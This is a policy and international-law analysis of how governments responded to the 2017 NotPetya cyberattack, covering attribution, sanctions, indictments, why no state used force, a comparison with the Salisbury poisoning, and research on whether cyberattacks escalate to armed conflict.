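The formal statements did not say which rule of international law Russia had broken. Britain and Estonia came closest. Britain condemned a "continued disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty". Estonia's foreign minister, Sven Mikser, accused Russia of disrespecting Ukraine's sovereignty and urged it to obey international law in cyberspace, according to The Baltic Times' *Estonia condemns Russia's cyberattack against Ukraine* (2018). Later that year, Britain's attorney general took the view that no rule protects sovereignty against cyber operations, which would make the Foreign Office's statement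 only a political complaint.

The accusers could also have cited a voluntary UN norm. In 2015 a group of government experts, including Russia's Andrei Krutskikh, agreed that states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure. ICDS argued that Russia had clearly violated this norm. The White House, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not mention the norm.

### Russia's denials

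Russia has consistently denied involvement. In July 2017 a Kremlin spokesman dismissed Ukraine's charge as "unfounded blanket accusations". In February 2018 Putin's spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the new accusations "unfounded and baseless" and part of a "Russophobic campaign". The Russian embassy in London complained that the British charge was "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018).

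According to ICDS, Russian officials routinely respond to such accusations by denying them, accusing the accuser and changing the subject. Alexander Yakovenko, the ambassador in London, accused other countries of ignoring a Russian draft treaty on cybercrime. On other occasions, officials have suggested that patriotic individuals carried out attacks from Russian territory.

The complaint about evidence was fair in February 2018, because the British and American governments had announced their conclusions without publishing the intelligence behind them. The 2015 UN report had said that accusations against states should be substantiated. A government has good reason to protect its sources, but outsiders then have to trust the government. ESET, a private security company, had partly filled the gap by publishing technical links between NotPetya and earlier attacks on Ukraine.

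The complaint became harder to sustain as the accusations grew more specific. Western governments first blamed the Russian military or state in general. In March 2018 the US Treasury mentioned the GRU, in July 2020 the EU identified Unit 74455, and in October 2020 American prosecutors named four men and said which malware each had helped to write.

### Sanctions and criminal charges

On 15 March 2018, a month after the White House promised consequences, the United States imposed sanctions on five organisations and nineteen people. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections*, three of the organisations and thirteen of the people were sanctioned for meddling in the 2016 election rather than for NotPetya. They did so chiefly through the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran fake social media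 accounts.

The part of the sanctions that dealt with NotPetya covered the GRU and six of its senior officials. It changed little, because the United States had already sanctioned the GRU and four of the six in December 2016. The Treasury did not accuse either of the two new targets, Sergei Afanasyev and Grigoriy Molchanov, of taking part in the attack. The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with them and blocked any property they had under American jurisdiction, though a Russian intelligence officer probably has little property in the United States.

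The EU moved more slowly, although it had prepared for such a case. Eight days before NotPetya, its foreign ministers agreed that the EU could respond jointly to malicious cyber activities, including with sanctions. The ministers condemned NotPetya and WannaCry in April 2018, but the EU took another thirteen months to create a legal basis for sanctions over cyberattacks. It first used these powers on 30 July 2020, against six people and three organisations, according to *EU imposes first ever cyber sanctions to protect itself from cyber-attacks* (2020), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

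Only one of the nine entries in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1127* (2020) concerned NotPetya. It lists Unit 74455 for NotPetya and for the attacks on Ukraine's power grid. The four Russians on the list had tried to break into the Wi-Fi of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and the remaining entries concerned Chinese and North Korean operations, so no individual faced an EU travel ban over NotPetya in 2020. The decision says the attack had "a significant effect" and was an "external threat" to the EU. These are the conditions for sanctions under EU law and do not correspond to a use of force or an armed attack. The decision also describes NotPetya as ransomware that blocked access to data, three years after Kaspersky and others had concluded that it was a wiper.

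American prosecutors treated the attack as a crime in the indictment they made public on 19 October 2020. It charges all six officers with conspiracy, wire fraud, damaging protected computers and aggravated identity theft. According to the US Department of Justice, three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion. Investigators had worked on the case for more than two years, with help from Ukraine, Georgia, South Korea, New Zealand and Britain and from companies including Google and Cisco.

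Wire fraud carries up to twenty years in prison and intentional damage up to ten. But Russia does not extradite its citizens, so a trial is unlikely unless one of the men travels to a country that would hand him over. The indictment's main value is that it made a detailed accusation public. Prosecutors would have to prove that accusation beyond reasonable doubt at trial, a higher standard than any government had to meet for its February 2018 statement.

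### What the law left open

Even if NotPetya was not an armed attack, its victims had several lawful ways to respond. ICDS listed indictments, expulsions, sanctions, leaks of hackers' personal information and covert cyber operations. The table compares the main options with what governments are known to have done.

| Response | Legal position | Known use over NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Public accusation | Needs no special justification | Ukraine in 2017, six governments in 2018 |
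| Expelling diplomats | Retorsion | None |
| Asset freezes and travel bans | Usually retorsion, but freezing a state's own property may have to qualify as a countermeasure | United States in 2018, EU in 2020 |
| Criminal charges | Domestic criminal law, for harm within the prosecuting country | United States in 2020 |
| Suspending an obligation owed to Russia | Countermeasure | None announced |
| Cyber operation against Russian systems | Countermeasure, if it would otherwise be unlawful | None |

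Governments responded to NotPetya only with accusations, sanctions and criminal charges. They did not expel diplomats over it, though they did so over other Russian acts. The United States expelled Russian diplomats after Russia interfered in its 2016 election. In late March 2018, weeks after the joint accusation over NotPetya, it and more than twenty other countries expelled Russian officials over the nerve agent poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England.

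Countermeasures would have required more preparation. A victim would first have had to identify which rule Russia had broken. It would also have had to call on Russia to stop, announce its intended response where feasible, keep the effects reversible as far as possible, and end the measures once Russia complied.

If NotPetya violated its victims' sovereignty, Denmark and the United States could have taken countermeasures, as could Ukraine. Because the attack was over, they would have had to seek reparation, but the February statements did not demand it. The accusing governments also did not agree that NotPetya had breached international law, the first requirement for countermeasures, and Britain's own legal position made a breach especially difficult to establish.

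The sanctions avoided these difficulties. The Treasury relied on an American statute and an executive order, and the EU relied on its own treaty and the 2019 sanctions decision. Neither claimed to be taking a countermeasure. Sanctions on individual officers are easy to justify as unfriendly but lawful acts, since no state has a general duty to let foreign officials hold bank accounts or cross its border. Sanctions on the GRU itself are harder to justify this way because it is an organ of the Russian state. If Russia had challenged a freeze of its property, the United States might have had to defend the freeze as a countermeasure.

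Some victims could also have responded with a cyber operation. *Responding to Hostile Cyber Operations* (Schmitt and Johnson, 2021) divides the law on such responses according to whether the original operation was an armed attack, a lesser use of force, some other breach of international law or a lawful act. If NotPetya was a breach that fell short of force, a victim could have disabled the servers that Unit 74455 used. It could not have responded with a wiper like NotPetya, because the malware would have spread to countries that had done nothing wrong, and a countermeasure against Russia gives no right to harm them.

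The United States has carried out operations of this general kind. Schmitt and Johnson cite two that became public through press reports. In 2018 the United States cut off the Internet Research Agency's internet access to prevent interference in that year's midterms, and in June 2019 it disabled Iranian computers used to plan attacks on oil tankers. The Internet Research Agency had been on the same sanctions list as the GRU, though for its role in the election campaign. In February 2018, ICDS had predicted that the United States would not use offensive cyber means against Russia unless American territory came under significant attack, and warned that covert operations risked escalation and harm to bystanders.

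A government may have responded covertly to NotPetya. The lack of a public record is weaker evidence against a covert response than against sanctions, which have no effect unless the government announces them. But a secret response could not have shown other states what consequences they would face for a similar attack.

### Did the response deter anything?

Some observers thought the accusation was itself an achievement. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) called it "a significant shift" that governments would now jointly accuse another state of a cyberattack. It also saw governments' priorities moving from negotiating rules for cyberspace to holding attackers to account. The main international talks on those rules, in the UN expert group where Cuba had objected to applying the right of self-defence, had collapsed in June 2017. ICDS was more critical but agreed that public attribution sent a strong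 signal.

Accusing Russia of NotPetya made later measures easier. When the US Treasury sanctioned the GRU, it cited the statements that the White House and Britain had made a month earlier. The accusation also set a pattern for joint action. On 24 February 2022, as Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled satellite equipment that the Ukrainian military used, with effects in several EU countries. Denmark and its partners blamed Russia in less than three months, whereas they had taken nearly eight months after NotPetya.

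Critics thought words would not be enough. The Cipher Brief's *Sanctions for NotPetya* said the White House had "deployed words to chide Russia", and its headline favoured sanctions. ICDS called the response "relatively minimal". It pointed out that American sanctions on North Korea over the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, and on Russia over the 2016 election, had not stopped either country. It also cited the cybersecurity expert Melissa Hathaway's argument that weak and unpredictable responses made cyberspace less stable. ICDS still wanted sanctions and indictments, but predicted that none of the available responses would deprive Russia of its "low-cost, low-risk, low-visibility" operations.

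NATO's leadership seemed to accept part of the criticism. In May 2018 Stoltenberg said that the alliance had to be able to respond to serious cyberattacks "even if they don't cross the Article 5 threshold". According to the Atlantic Council's *Stoltenberg Provides Details of NATO’s Cyber Policy* (2018), the options he listed ranged from diplomatic and economic sanctions to conventional forces.

Sandworm's later record mostly supports the critics, though some of its operations came too early to show whether the joint accusation deterred it. Malware called Olympic Destroyer struck the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea on 9 February 2018, six days before that accusation. Prosecutors say that two of the officers who wrote parts of NotPetya also worked on Olympic Destroyer, so Ukraine's accusation in July 2017 had evidently not stopped them.

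The operations after February 2018 are a better test. In April, weeks after the American sanctions, the group sent deceptive emails to the OPCW and a British defence laboratory, which were both investigating the Skripal poisoning. The same month, ESET caught it trying to plant a new backdoor, and other GRU officers travelled to The Hague to break into the OPCW's Wi-Fi, but Dutch military intelligence stopped them. The group then targeted a large media company in Georgia, tried to enter the Georgian parliament's network and defaced many Georgian websites. The alleged conspiracy continued until at least October 2019.

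None of the later operations listed in the indictment caused damage comparable to NotPetya's. The response may have deterred the worst attacks, though not lesser ones, but the attackers had other reasons not to repeat NotPetya. They had given up their access to M.E.Doc, and the malware had also damaged Russian companies, as Britain noted in its accusation. The indictment also includes only the operations that American prosecutors chose to charge.

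The satellite attack of 2022 weakens the argument further. The Danish Ministry of Defence's *Russia behind destructive cyberattack against satellite equipment* attributes another destructive operation that harmed bystanders in Europe to Russia, though it does not name Sandworm. Denmark's foreign minister, Jeppe Kofod, called the consequences in EU countries "completely unacceptable". By then the victims of NotPetya had accused, sanctioned and indicted the people they held responsible. The satellite attack had a clearer military purpose than NotPetya and came at the start of an invasion, when the prospect of further sanctions for hacking can hardly have mattered much to Moscow. The measures taken since 2018 may have made the consequences of smaller attacks more serious for Russia, but they did not prevent it from using destructive malware again when it saw a military advantage.

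## Why did no government choose force?

Governments probably had several reasons for not using force. At least three might each have been enough: the harm was limited, Russia has nuclear weapons, and milder responses were available. The use of a cyberattack seems to have mattered less to that decision than to the weak response that followed. Ukraine's partners took nearly eight months to blame Russia, imposed few new penalties and did not say which law it had broken.

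On 4 March 2018, seventeen days after Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya, Sergei Skripal was poisoned with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain called the poisoning an unlawful use of force by Russia, but did not respond to it with force either.

In their formal accusations over NotPetya, governments said who was responsible but not why they had ruled out force. Outsiders have to infer the reasons, and can do so by comparing what governments did with what they would have done if a given explanation were true.

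### The harm was too small

NotPetya is not known to have killed anyone and broke no machinery, so a claim of self-defence would have been weak. Tatyana Bolton had led cyber policy work at CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian networks. She said in R Street's *Why Vladimir Putin Wants A Deal to Prevent ‘Cyber Pearl Harbor’* that loss of life or "significant physical destruction" would probably be needed before the United States responded outside cyberspace. She was speaking during Joe Biden's presidency, so her remark is only indirect evidence of how the Trump administration reasoned about NotPetya.

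After North Korean hackers attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, President Obama publicly called the attack "cyber-vandalism" and said it was not an act of war. In its four-sentence statement on NotPetya, the White House did not say whether that attack was an act of war.

The law was probably not the main constraint, because the victims could still have used countermeasures and none announced any. The law also doesn't explain Ukraine's restraint, since Russia's invasion had already given it a right to defend itself. Ukraine's military weakness and the danger of a wider war are better explanations.

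The United States had more legal room to respond with force than its allies because it takes a broader view of self-defence, but it did not say whether it considered NotPetya a use of force. The public record therefore does not show whether officials decided that the attack fell below the threshold or never considered the question.

The size of the harm could also have mattered without any legal advice, because a minister could see that bombing Russia over Merck's lost sales would be out of proportion.

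### Attribution took months

The attack was over by the time the United States and Britain publicly identified the attacker. Kaminska (2021), in *Restraint under conditions of uncertainty*, treats this delay as part of a wider pattern in how the United States responds to cyberattacks. She describes the country as a "risk society", a term from the sociologists Ulrich Beck and Anthony Giddens for a society preoccupied with preventing the uncertain side effects of its own technology. In her view, such a society will generally not impose a serious penalty while there is even a slight risk of blaming the wrong state. That risk is hard to eliminate in cyberspace because many groups can reuse the same tools, as the makers of WannaCry and NotPetya both did with EternalBlue.

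Delay also weakened the political effect of the response. On 16 February 2018, the day after the White House blamed Russia for NotPetya, the US Justice Department charged thirteen Russians and three companies with interfering in the 2016 election. The charges dominated the headlines. When the Treasury announced sanctions a month later, it grouped NotPetya with the election interference and other Russian hacking. Kaminska argues that this blurred the connection between the attack and the sanctions, which left Moscow with little idea of what penalty a similar attack would bring.

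The Washington Times (2018), citing Reuters, quoted an unnamed senior American official who called the sanctions process "long" and "arduous" but said the government went ahead "when the evidence is there and we're ready". This supports the claim that gathering evidence and preparing sanctions took time, but the official was not quoted on military force.

Doubts about the culprit cannot explain the whole delay. Ukraine blamed Russia within four days, and in January 2018 the Washington Post reported that the CIA had concluded that the Russian military was responsible. A government that knows who attacked it may still wait to protect its sources or bring its allies along. The response also did not become much tougher once the doubt had gone, as it should have if doubt had been the main obstacle. Most of the targets that the United States sanctioned over NotPetya in March 2018 were already under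 sanctions.

The delay may also have been partly due to reluctance to respond. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) explains that the White House had rarely blamed foreign states for cyberattacks because doing so was geopolitically risky and "seemed to demand a response". It lists only three such cases under Obama, though it omits the Sony hack. A government that did not want to respond therefore had a reason to delay naming the attacker.

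### The damage abroad looked unintended

A government that believed Russia had hit its companies by accident would have had less reason to retaliate and little reason to expect another attack. The White House's description of NotPetya as "reckless and indiscriminate" partly fits this view, since recklessness falls short of intent. But Denmark's defence minister called the damage deliberate, and Denmark still did not seek a military response.

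Kaminska notes that the purpose of NotPetya remains ambiguous, while American prosecutors said plainly that the election interference was meant to undermine trust in the US political system. This may help explain why the election interference drew more attention in Washington.

Intent cannot explain the absence of a military response, however, because the United States also refrained from using force after attacks that were clearly aimed at it. From December 2011 to May 2013, Iranian hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic to knock them offline. In 2014, Iran attacked the Sands casino company and North Korea attacked Sony.

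### The losses were scattered among private companies

NotPetya's losses were spread across companies in many countries, and no government outside Ukraine faced a national emergency. The companies repaired their own networks, and some could claim on insurance. If this is why governments held back, an attack that concentrated its harm on a public service should have drawn a stronger response.

WannaCry provides a test, at least for Britain. Kaminska reports that the attack affected 80 hospital trusts and 595 general practices in the National Health Service and led to 20,000 cancelled appointments and operations. A Foreign Office minister promised consequences for those who attack Britain in cyberspace. As far as is publicly known, Britain then only blamed North Korea and condemned the attack.

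Harm to a public service was therefore not enough to bring a tougher response. The comparison is imperfect because WannaCry, like NotPetya, spread indiscriminately, and because North Korea also has nuclear weapons.

Six governments coordinated an accusation within two days, although scattered losses might also have made it harder for governments to act together. The six agreed on much less about what should follow, and only the United States promised "international consequences".

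### Governments feared retaliation

Russia's nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation, since they would discourage NATO governments from striking Russia over almost any grievance short of a major attack. This explanation is plausible but hard to test on Russian cases, because it predicts restraint in nearly all of them.

The Iranian attacks on American banks make a better test, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, recalled that the first instinct was to "attack back". Officials considered breaking into servers in Iran to stop the attacks at their source, but fear of a larger counterattack on the banks discouraged even this limited operation. The United States instead asked 120 countries to help disrupt the networks of hijacked computers that sent the traffic.

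American officials reasoned similarly about Russia in 2016. According to the investigative reporting that Kaminska cites, Obama approved a covert plan to place damaging cyber capabilities in Russian infrastructure, and the White House considered sanctions that could "crater" the Russian economy. Officials held back from such measures before the election because they feared escalation. Clapper worried about an attack on the power grid, and Obama worried that Russia might hack the vote count. One decision-maker said the Russians "could do more damage to us in a cyber war".

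This testimony comes from participants, but it concerns a different attack and a different administration. It is also about cyber retaliation rather than nuclear war, which is unsurprising because the officials were discussing hacking and sanctions, and these were unlikely to provoke a nuclear response. A missile strike on a GRU building would have raised the nuclear danger immediately. Nuclear weapons therefore best explain why a strike on Russia was out of the question, while America's dependence on computers helps explain its caution about milder measures.

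Kaminska adds that a cyber counterattack could spread out of control. NotPetya damaged the Russian oil company Rosneft, and retaliatory malware might likewise have harmed the country that released it or its allies. She sees this as a particular problem because the strategist Thomas Schelling advised states to retaliate in the same "currency" as the offence, so that the enemy understands what the reprisal is for. The danger of runaway malware can explain why the United States did not answer with a wiper, but not why it did not use conventional weapons, which do not spread through computer networks.

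Kaminska's broader theory is also hard to disprove. In 2018 US Cyber Command, which runs American military cyber operations, adopted a strategy of "persistent engagement", meaning continual efforts to disrupt adversaries inside their own networks. Critics feared this would cause escalation. Kaminska interprets the strategy as another way for a cautious society to manage risk, since it aims to prevent attacks through limited and mostly secret action. But if both restraint and continual disruption count as caution, it is unclear what behaviour would count against the theory. She acknowledges that generalising from the United States alone is difficult.

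The pattern continued under a third president. In a later article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Kaminska noted that the Biden White House quickly rejected a New York Times report that it was preparing a "cyberstrike" against Russia over SolarWinds, a large hacking campaign. That case is weaker evidence than NotPetya, because SolarWinds appears to have been espionage, which the United States also conducts.

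### Cheaper responses were available

Governments could respond without fighting, through accusations, sanctions and criminal charges. In February 2018 the US government said it was "reviewing a range of options", according to ITPro's *NotPetya ransomware* (2018), and one official told Reuters that some American response was a "certainty". Sanctions followed within weeks. These measures were a reasonable alternative to force because the attack had caused financial losses but no deaths.

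Governments had easier measures than force, but that does not explain why they used so few of them. They expelled no diplomats over NotPetya, though expulsions are lawful, quick and easy to reverse. The United States also chose mild measures after the 2016 election, and the official who oversaw sanctions policy under Obama later called them "frankly inadequate". Clapper wrote in his memoirs that the response did not match the offence but the administration was not prepared to go further.

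Broad sanctions can also hurt the country that imposes them. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber security policy in Obama's White House, told Kaminska that states had to be "very judicious" with financial sanctions because targeted countries might build a system that would "completely bypass New York". In 2019 the United States lifted sanctions on the Russian aluminium company Rusal after American businesses complained about rising prices. Such harm could explain why the United States did not punish the Russian economy over NotPetya, but not why it named so few new individuals, since freezing an intelligence officer's assets has little effect on world markets.

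Governments may have supplemented these measures with a secret operation. Government Executive observed that the promised consequences might include a retaliatory attack, which the United States would not have to announce. Kaminska gives two reasons to doubt a large secret attack. Malware often spreads beyond its target, so security companies would probably have found it. A government that had publicly promised consequences would also look weak if nobody saw any. These arguments have little bearing on a small, precise operation. The American operation that cut off Russia's Internet Research Agency during the 2018 midterms became public only months later.

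### Governments wanted to keep their own options open

States that run cyber operations have a reason to avoid a broad definition of force. If the United States had declared that destroying data in another country was an armed attack, it would have given its own targets an argument for military retaliation. The United States condemned NotPetya as reckless without saying which rule it broke, which is consistent with that concern.

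This was part of a wider habit. Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany, two international lawyers, examined eleven cyber operations, including NotPetya, that took place after the first *Tallinn Manual* appeared in 2013. They found that states had uneven interest in making the law clearer and were not certain to accept the Manual's rules. *War without words* responds that the question is whether the Manual is gradually becoming a reference point for states, since nobody can expect it to work like an on/off switch. Efrony and Shany thought that the growing need for joint responses might make the rules more attractive. The legal positions that many states have published since then partly support that prediction, but it is easier for a state to publish a general position than a verdict on a real attack.

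American officials had reasons to avoid such verdicts. In 2014 Michael Rogers, the nominee to lead Cyber Command, told the Senate that the American criteria for judging events in cyberspace were classified. He expected other countries to apply different definitions. In January 2017 the Pentagon's general counsel issued a memorandum that departed from an older American view that breaking into another country's computers could violate its sovereignty. Britain's attorney general later took a similar position. Narrower rules would forbid fewer of a country's own operations.

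France does not fit this explanation well. It has its own offensive cyber forces, yet it has taken the broadest published position on economic damage. Having offensive capabilities does not necessarily make a government avoid broad rules.

Governments' desire for freedom of action explains their silence on the law better than it explains why none used force. A strike would have required a public claim of self-defence, so fear of setting a precedent would have made it politically harder. But a government with a strong enough reason to strike would probably have done so anyway. The evidence that governments were protecting their freedom of action is also circumstantial. Officials may have avoided legal terms because their lawyers disagreed, or because allies could not settle on wording.

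### The public did not demand more

Most people experienced NotPetya, if at all, as a delayed delivery or a large company's poor quarterly results. In a review of earlier research, *Responding to Uncertainty* reports that individuals have little concern about cyber security and that this is hard to change, but that attacks with casualties produce support for retaliation. On that evidence, NotPetya would have created little public pressure to use force.

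The slow attribution may have reduced the pressure further. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), an experiment with 2,025 Americans, starts from the idea that people need some confidence about who the attacker is before they back a response. The American and British governments did not publicly name the attacker for nearly eight months after NotPetya, and their caution may partly explain the public's indifference.

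Members of Congress pointed out that many of the targets sanctioned in March 2018 had already faced penalties under Obama. Rogers, by then head of both Cyber Command and the NSA, had told senators that Putin had paid "little price" for the election interference. These were complaints about weak penalties, not calls for war. The Danish and British ministers who used the language of war did not ask for military action either.

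Low public demand made it easy for governments to do little, but the response to the Salisbury poisoning suggests that leaders would not have used force even if voters had been angrier. The poisoning caused much more alarm in Britain than NotPetya did, and the British government still did not use force.

### How Britain responded to Salisbury

The nerve agent injured Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer, Nick Bailey. Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament on 12 March that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible, and asked Moscow for an explanation. Russia gave none that Britain considered credible. Two days later, in *PM Commons Statement on Salisbury incident response*, May (2018) called the poisoning "an unlawful use of force by the Russian State against the United Kingdom".

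May did not call it an armed attack or claim a right to strike back. Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats it had identified as undeclared intelligence officers, suspended high-level contacts and withdrew an invitation to Russia's foreign minister. It also said it would freeze Russian state assets where there was evidence Russia might use them to threaten people or property in Britain. No ministers or members of the royal family would attend that summer's football World Cup in Russia. May said the government could not disclose some of its other measures for security reasons.

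| | NotPetya | Salisbury |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Wiped computers in dozens of countries, no known deaths | Three people injured, no deaths by the time Britain responded |
| Relation to Britain | Aimed at Ukraine, with British companies among the bystanders | Carried out on British soil |
| British accusation | After 233 days | After eight days |
| Stated confidence | "Almost certainly" | "Highly likely", then "no alternative conclusion" |
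| Legal description | No rule named | "Unlawful use of force" |
| Britain's public response | Accusation | Accusation, 23 expulsions and other diplomatic and security measures |
| Military force | None | None |

Britain quickly identified the culprit in the Salisbury poisoning, which took place on British territory and caused physical injuries. The attackers had used a banned chemical weapon against particular people, so nobody could treat the poisoning as an accident. Britain also had no chemical weapons programme to protect, which made it easier to call the attack a use of force. These differences should all have made a military response more likely than after NotPetya, but Britain did not use force.

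Restraint therefore did not require slow attribution, accidental damage, scattered losses or concern about cyber precedents. Both cases involved limited harm, a nuclear-armed opponent and the availability of milder measures. The murder of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer poisoned in London in 2006, also fits this pattern. Britain responded by expelling four diplomats.

Salisbury also weakens the idea that the response to NotPetya depended entirely on its legal label. As it did after Salisbury, Britain could have called NotPetya a use of force but not an armed attack, and expelled diplomats. That label would have strengthened its case for countermeasures without committing it to a strike.

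Salisbury, an attempted murder in one city, is a poor guide to how governments would respond to physical sabotage on NotPetya's economic scale. If Russian agents had burned down the data centres of Merck, Maersk and Saint-Gobain, governments would probably have faced much more pressure for a tougher response, even if nobody had died. Salisbury is strong evidence that governments can hold back even when an attack is not a cyberattack, but weak evidence that the use of malware made no difference to their response to NotPetya.

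### Why NotPetya drew no expulsions

The clearest difference between the two responses is that more than twenty countries followed Britain in expelling Russian officials over the Salisbury poisoning, while none did so over NotPetya. Greater certainty about the culprit cannot explain this, because Britain judged Russia "almost certainly" responsible for NotPetya and "highly likely" to be responsible for Salisbury, which is a weaker judgement. Russia's refusal to explain the nerve agent did, however, add to Britain's confidence that it was behind the Salisbury attack.

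The use of computers cannot explain the difference between the responses to Salisbury and NotPetya either. The United States expelled Russian diplomats after the interference in its 2016 election, much of which consisted of hacking and online propaganda. In both the election interference and the Salisbury poisoning, Russia had deliberately targeted the country that responded first. May (2018), in *PM Commons statement on National Security and Russia*, described the poisoning as "an indiscriminate and reckless act against the United Kingdom". The White House had also called NotPetya indiscriminate and reckless, but described it as part of a campaign against Ukraine.

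Many of the countries that expelled Russians over Salisbury had not been attacked but were supporting a close ally that had taken the lead. NotPetya's main victim was Ukraine, which did not belong to NATO or the EU and was already at war. Its partners eventually endorsed its accusation but took no comparable diplomatic action. The United States and Denmark were also victims and could have led such a response, but neither did.

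The use of a cyberattack may have indirectly made governments less likely to choose force. Malware can cross borders without its makers choosing each victim, which helped make foreign companies look like bystanders. Using malware also slowed attribution and left no injured person for the public to identify with. A physical attack could have the same features, but they are more common in cyberattacks.

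### What evidence would separate the explanations

Governments had more reasons than they needed to avoid military force. Limited harm, nuclear deterrence and cheaper alternatives were all present after both NotPetya and Salisbury, so it is impossible to tell from these cases which mattered most. Governments would probably not have used force even if one of the three had been absent. If Iran had released NotPetya, for example, there would have been no nuclear danger, but the harm would still have been limited and sanctions would still have been available.

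It is easier to investigate why the other responses were weak, because each explanation would leave different evidence in internal papers. If doubt about the culprit was decisive, the papers should show governments preparing tougher measures and waiting for proof. If officials mainly saw themselves as bystanders, the papers should show little interest in tougher measures even after the proof arrived. The table lists records that would help test these explanations.

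| Evidence | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Legal advice to American, British and Danish ministers between June 2017 and February 2018 | Whether lawyers judged NotPetya to be below the threshold, disagreed about it or never received the question |
| Option papers for the US National Security Council | Whether officials considered military or cyber retaliation, and why they rejected it |
| Dated intelligence assessments | How long governments knew the culprit before they said so |
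| Records of NATO consultations | Whether any ally raised Article 5 or asked for a stronger joint response |
| Correspondence between allies about the February 2018 statements | Whether they omitted legal terms to protect their own operations or because they could not agree |
| Testimony from White House officials such as Tom Bossert | Which risks seemed most important, including any that nobody wrote down |

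Even complete records might not show what role nuclear weapons played in the decision not to use force. If no option paper mentioned a military strike, officials may have thought the harm too small to justify one, or may have taken the nuclear danger so much for granted that they never wrote it down. The best way to find out would be to interview officials and ask, for example, how they would have treated the same attack from Iran, which has no nuclear weapons.

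Those answers would need checking against the documents. Kaminska warns that policymakers' public statements may serve strategic purposes, and she used interviews to corroborate the ones she quotes. A former minister may be more comfortable saying that the law ruled out a strike than admitting that the government feared Russia or never considered striking.

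## Do cyberattacks usually lead to armed conflict?

Most cyberattacks between hostile states draw a mild response or none, and as of 2020 no state was known to have used military force against another in reply to one. Scholars disagree about how much this proves, because few attacks have done as much harm as NotPetya and most took place while the major powers were at peace with one another.

Cyberattacks can become more frequent and destructive without leading to physical force. Researchers often use "escalation" both for that trend and for the move to physical force. Here, *escalation* means only the move to physical force, and *intensification* means cyberattacks becoming more frequent or destructive.

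### Incident records

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness catalogued cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and compared them with the responses. Rivals tended to respond only to the less serious incidents. Most responses stayed "within one step of the original incident" in severity, according to a passage quoted in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019). Incidents became more common, but the increase came from espionage and disruption rather than from attacks that damaged systems.

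The catalogue ends three years before NotPetya, so it offers little evidence about attacks of that size. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, also doubt that researchers should look for a direct reply to each incident. A government may tolerate several intrusions and then respond to all of them together, or change its whole strategy. They instead compare four points a decade apart. The United States' central cyber force had no staff in 1988, about 25 in 1998, more than 900 by 2011 and at least 6,200 by 2018. Attacks became more aggressive over the same decades, from computer worms and espionage to blackouts in Ukraine.

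Some of that growth followed the spread of computers, but Healey and Jervis argue that attackers also took greater risks with old techniques. Chinese hackers broke into both American presidential campaigns in 2008 but only collected intelligence, whereas Russia released the emails it stole in 2016. This is good evidence that cyber conflict has intensified. Staff numbers are a poor measure of the danger, since some of those staff defend networks. Forty years of intensification had still not led one state to make an armed reply against another.

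*From Protest to Power Plant* (Derbyshire, Selck-Paulsson and colleagues, 2025) describes hackers who present themselves as activists and who, since 2022, have moved from knocking websites offline to attacking the computers that run industrial machinery. In June 2022 a purportedly pro-Israel group, Predatory Sparrow, caused physical effects at three Iranian steel companies. In 2023 CyberAv3ngers, a group reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, attacked industrial controllers and left 180 customers of one facility without water for two days.

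Derbyshire and colleagues grade such attacks on a scale that rises from nuisance to disruption, destabilisation and finally harm to life. NotPetya would count as disruption in most countries and perhaps as destabilisation in Ukraine. It did far more economic damage than the water attack but lacked the physical effects of the steelworks attacks.

The war in Ukraine allows a different test, because the two sides were already fighting. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019) compared the timing of cyberattacks and physical violence there, using data from before NotPetya. They found that cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting, and data from Syria's civil war gave a similar result. This cannot show whether a cyberattack could start a war. But it counts against the idea that cyberattacks readily provoke violence, because enemies at war have fewer reasons to hold back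 than states at peace.

Cyberattacks also mattered less in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 than some had expected. Bateman concluded in a Carnegie Endowment paper that Russia's disruptive and destructive cyberattacks may have helped modestly at the start and then did negligible damage. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022) explains that an army can, in principle, use malware to blind radar or disrupt an enemy's command systems. But such attacks have to work at the right moment, and once a war has begun, artillery is usually easier to use.

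Eichensehr (2022), in *Ukraine, Cyberattacks, and the Lessons for International Law*, offers two broad explanations for why cyberattacks played a small role in the first months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine's defences may have worked, with help from American cyber teams and companies such as Microsoft, or Russia may have chosen not to launch more attacks. Under either explanation, Russia used cyberattacks to support a war it had already decided to fight, rather than going to war over hacking.

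### What the public would support

Governments rarely publish their deliberations, so researchers have often surveyed the public instead. Public opinion could matter more after a cyberattack than after a bombing, because leaders can gauge it during the time it takes to identify the attacker.

In a 2019 survey experiment by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans judged the same damage, such as the destruction of a power plant, to be less severe when a cyberattack caused it than when a conventional weapon did. They were also more reluctant to respond to a cyberattack with force. Kreps and Schneider called this gap a firebreak, a term from nuclear strategy for a sharp line between kinds of weapon. The International Court of Justice applies the rules on force whatever weapon a state uses, so the respondents were more tolerant of cyberattacks than international law is.

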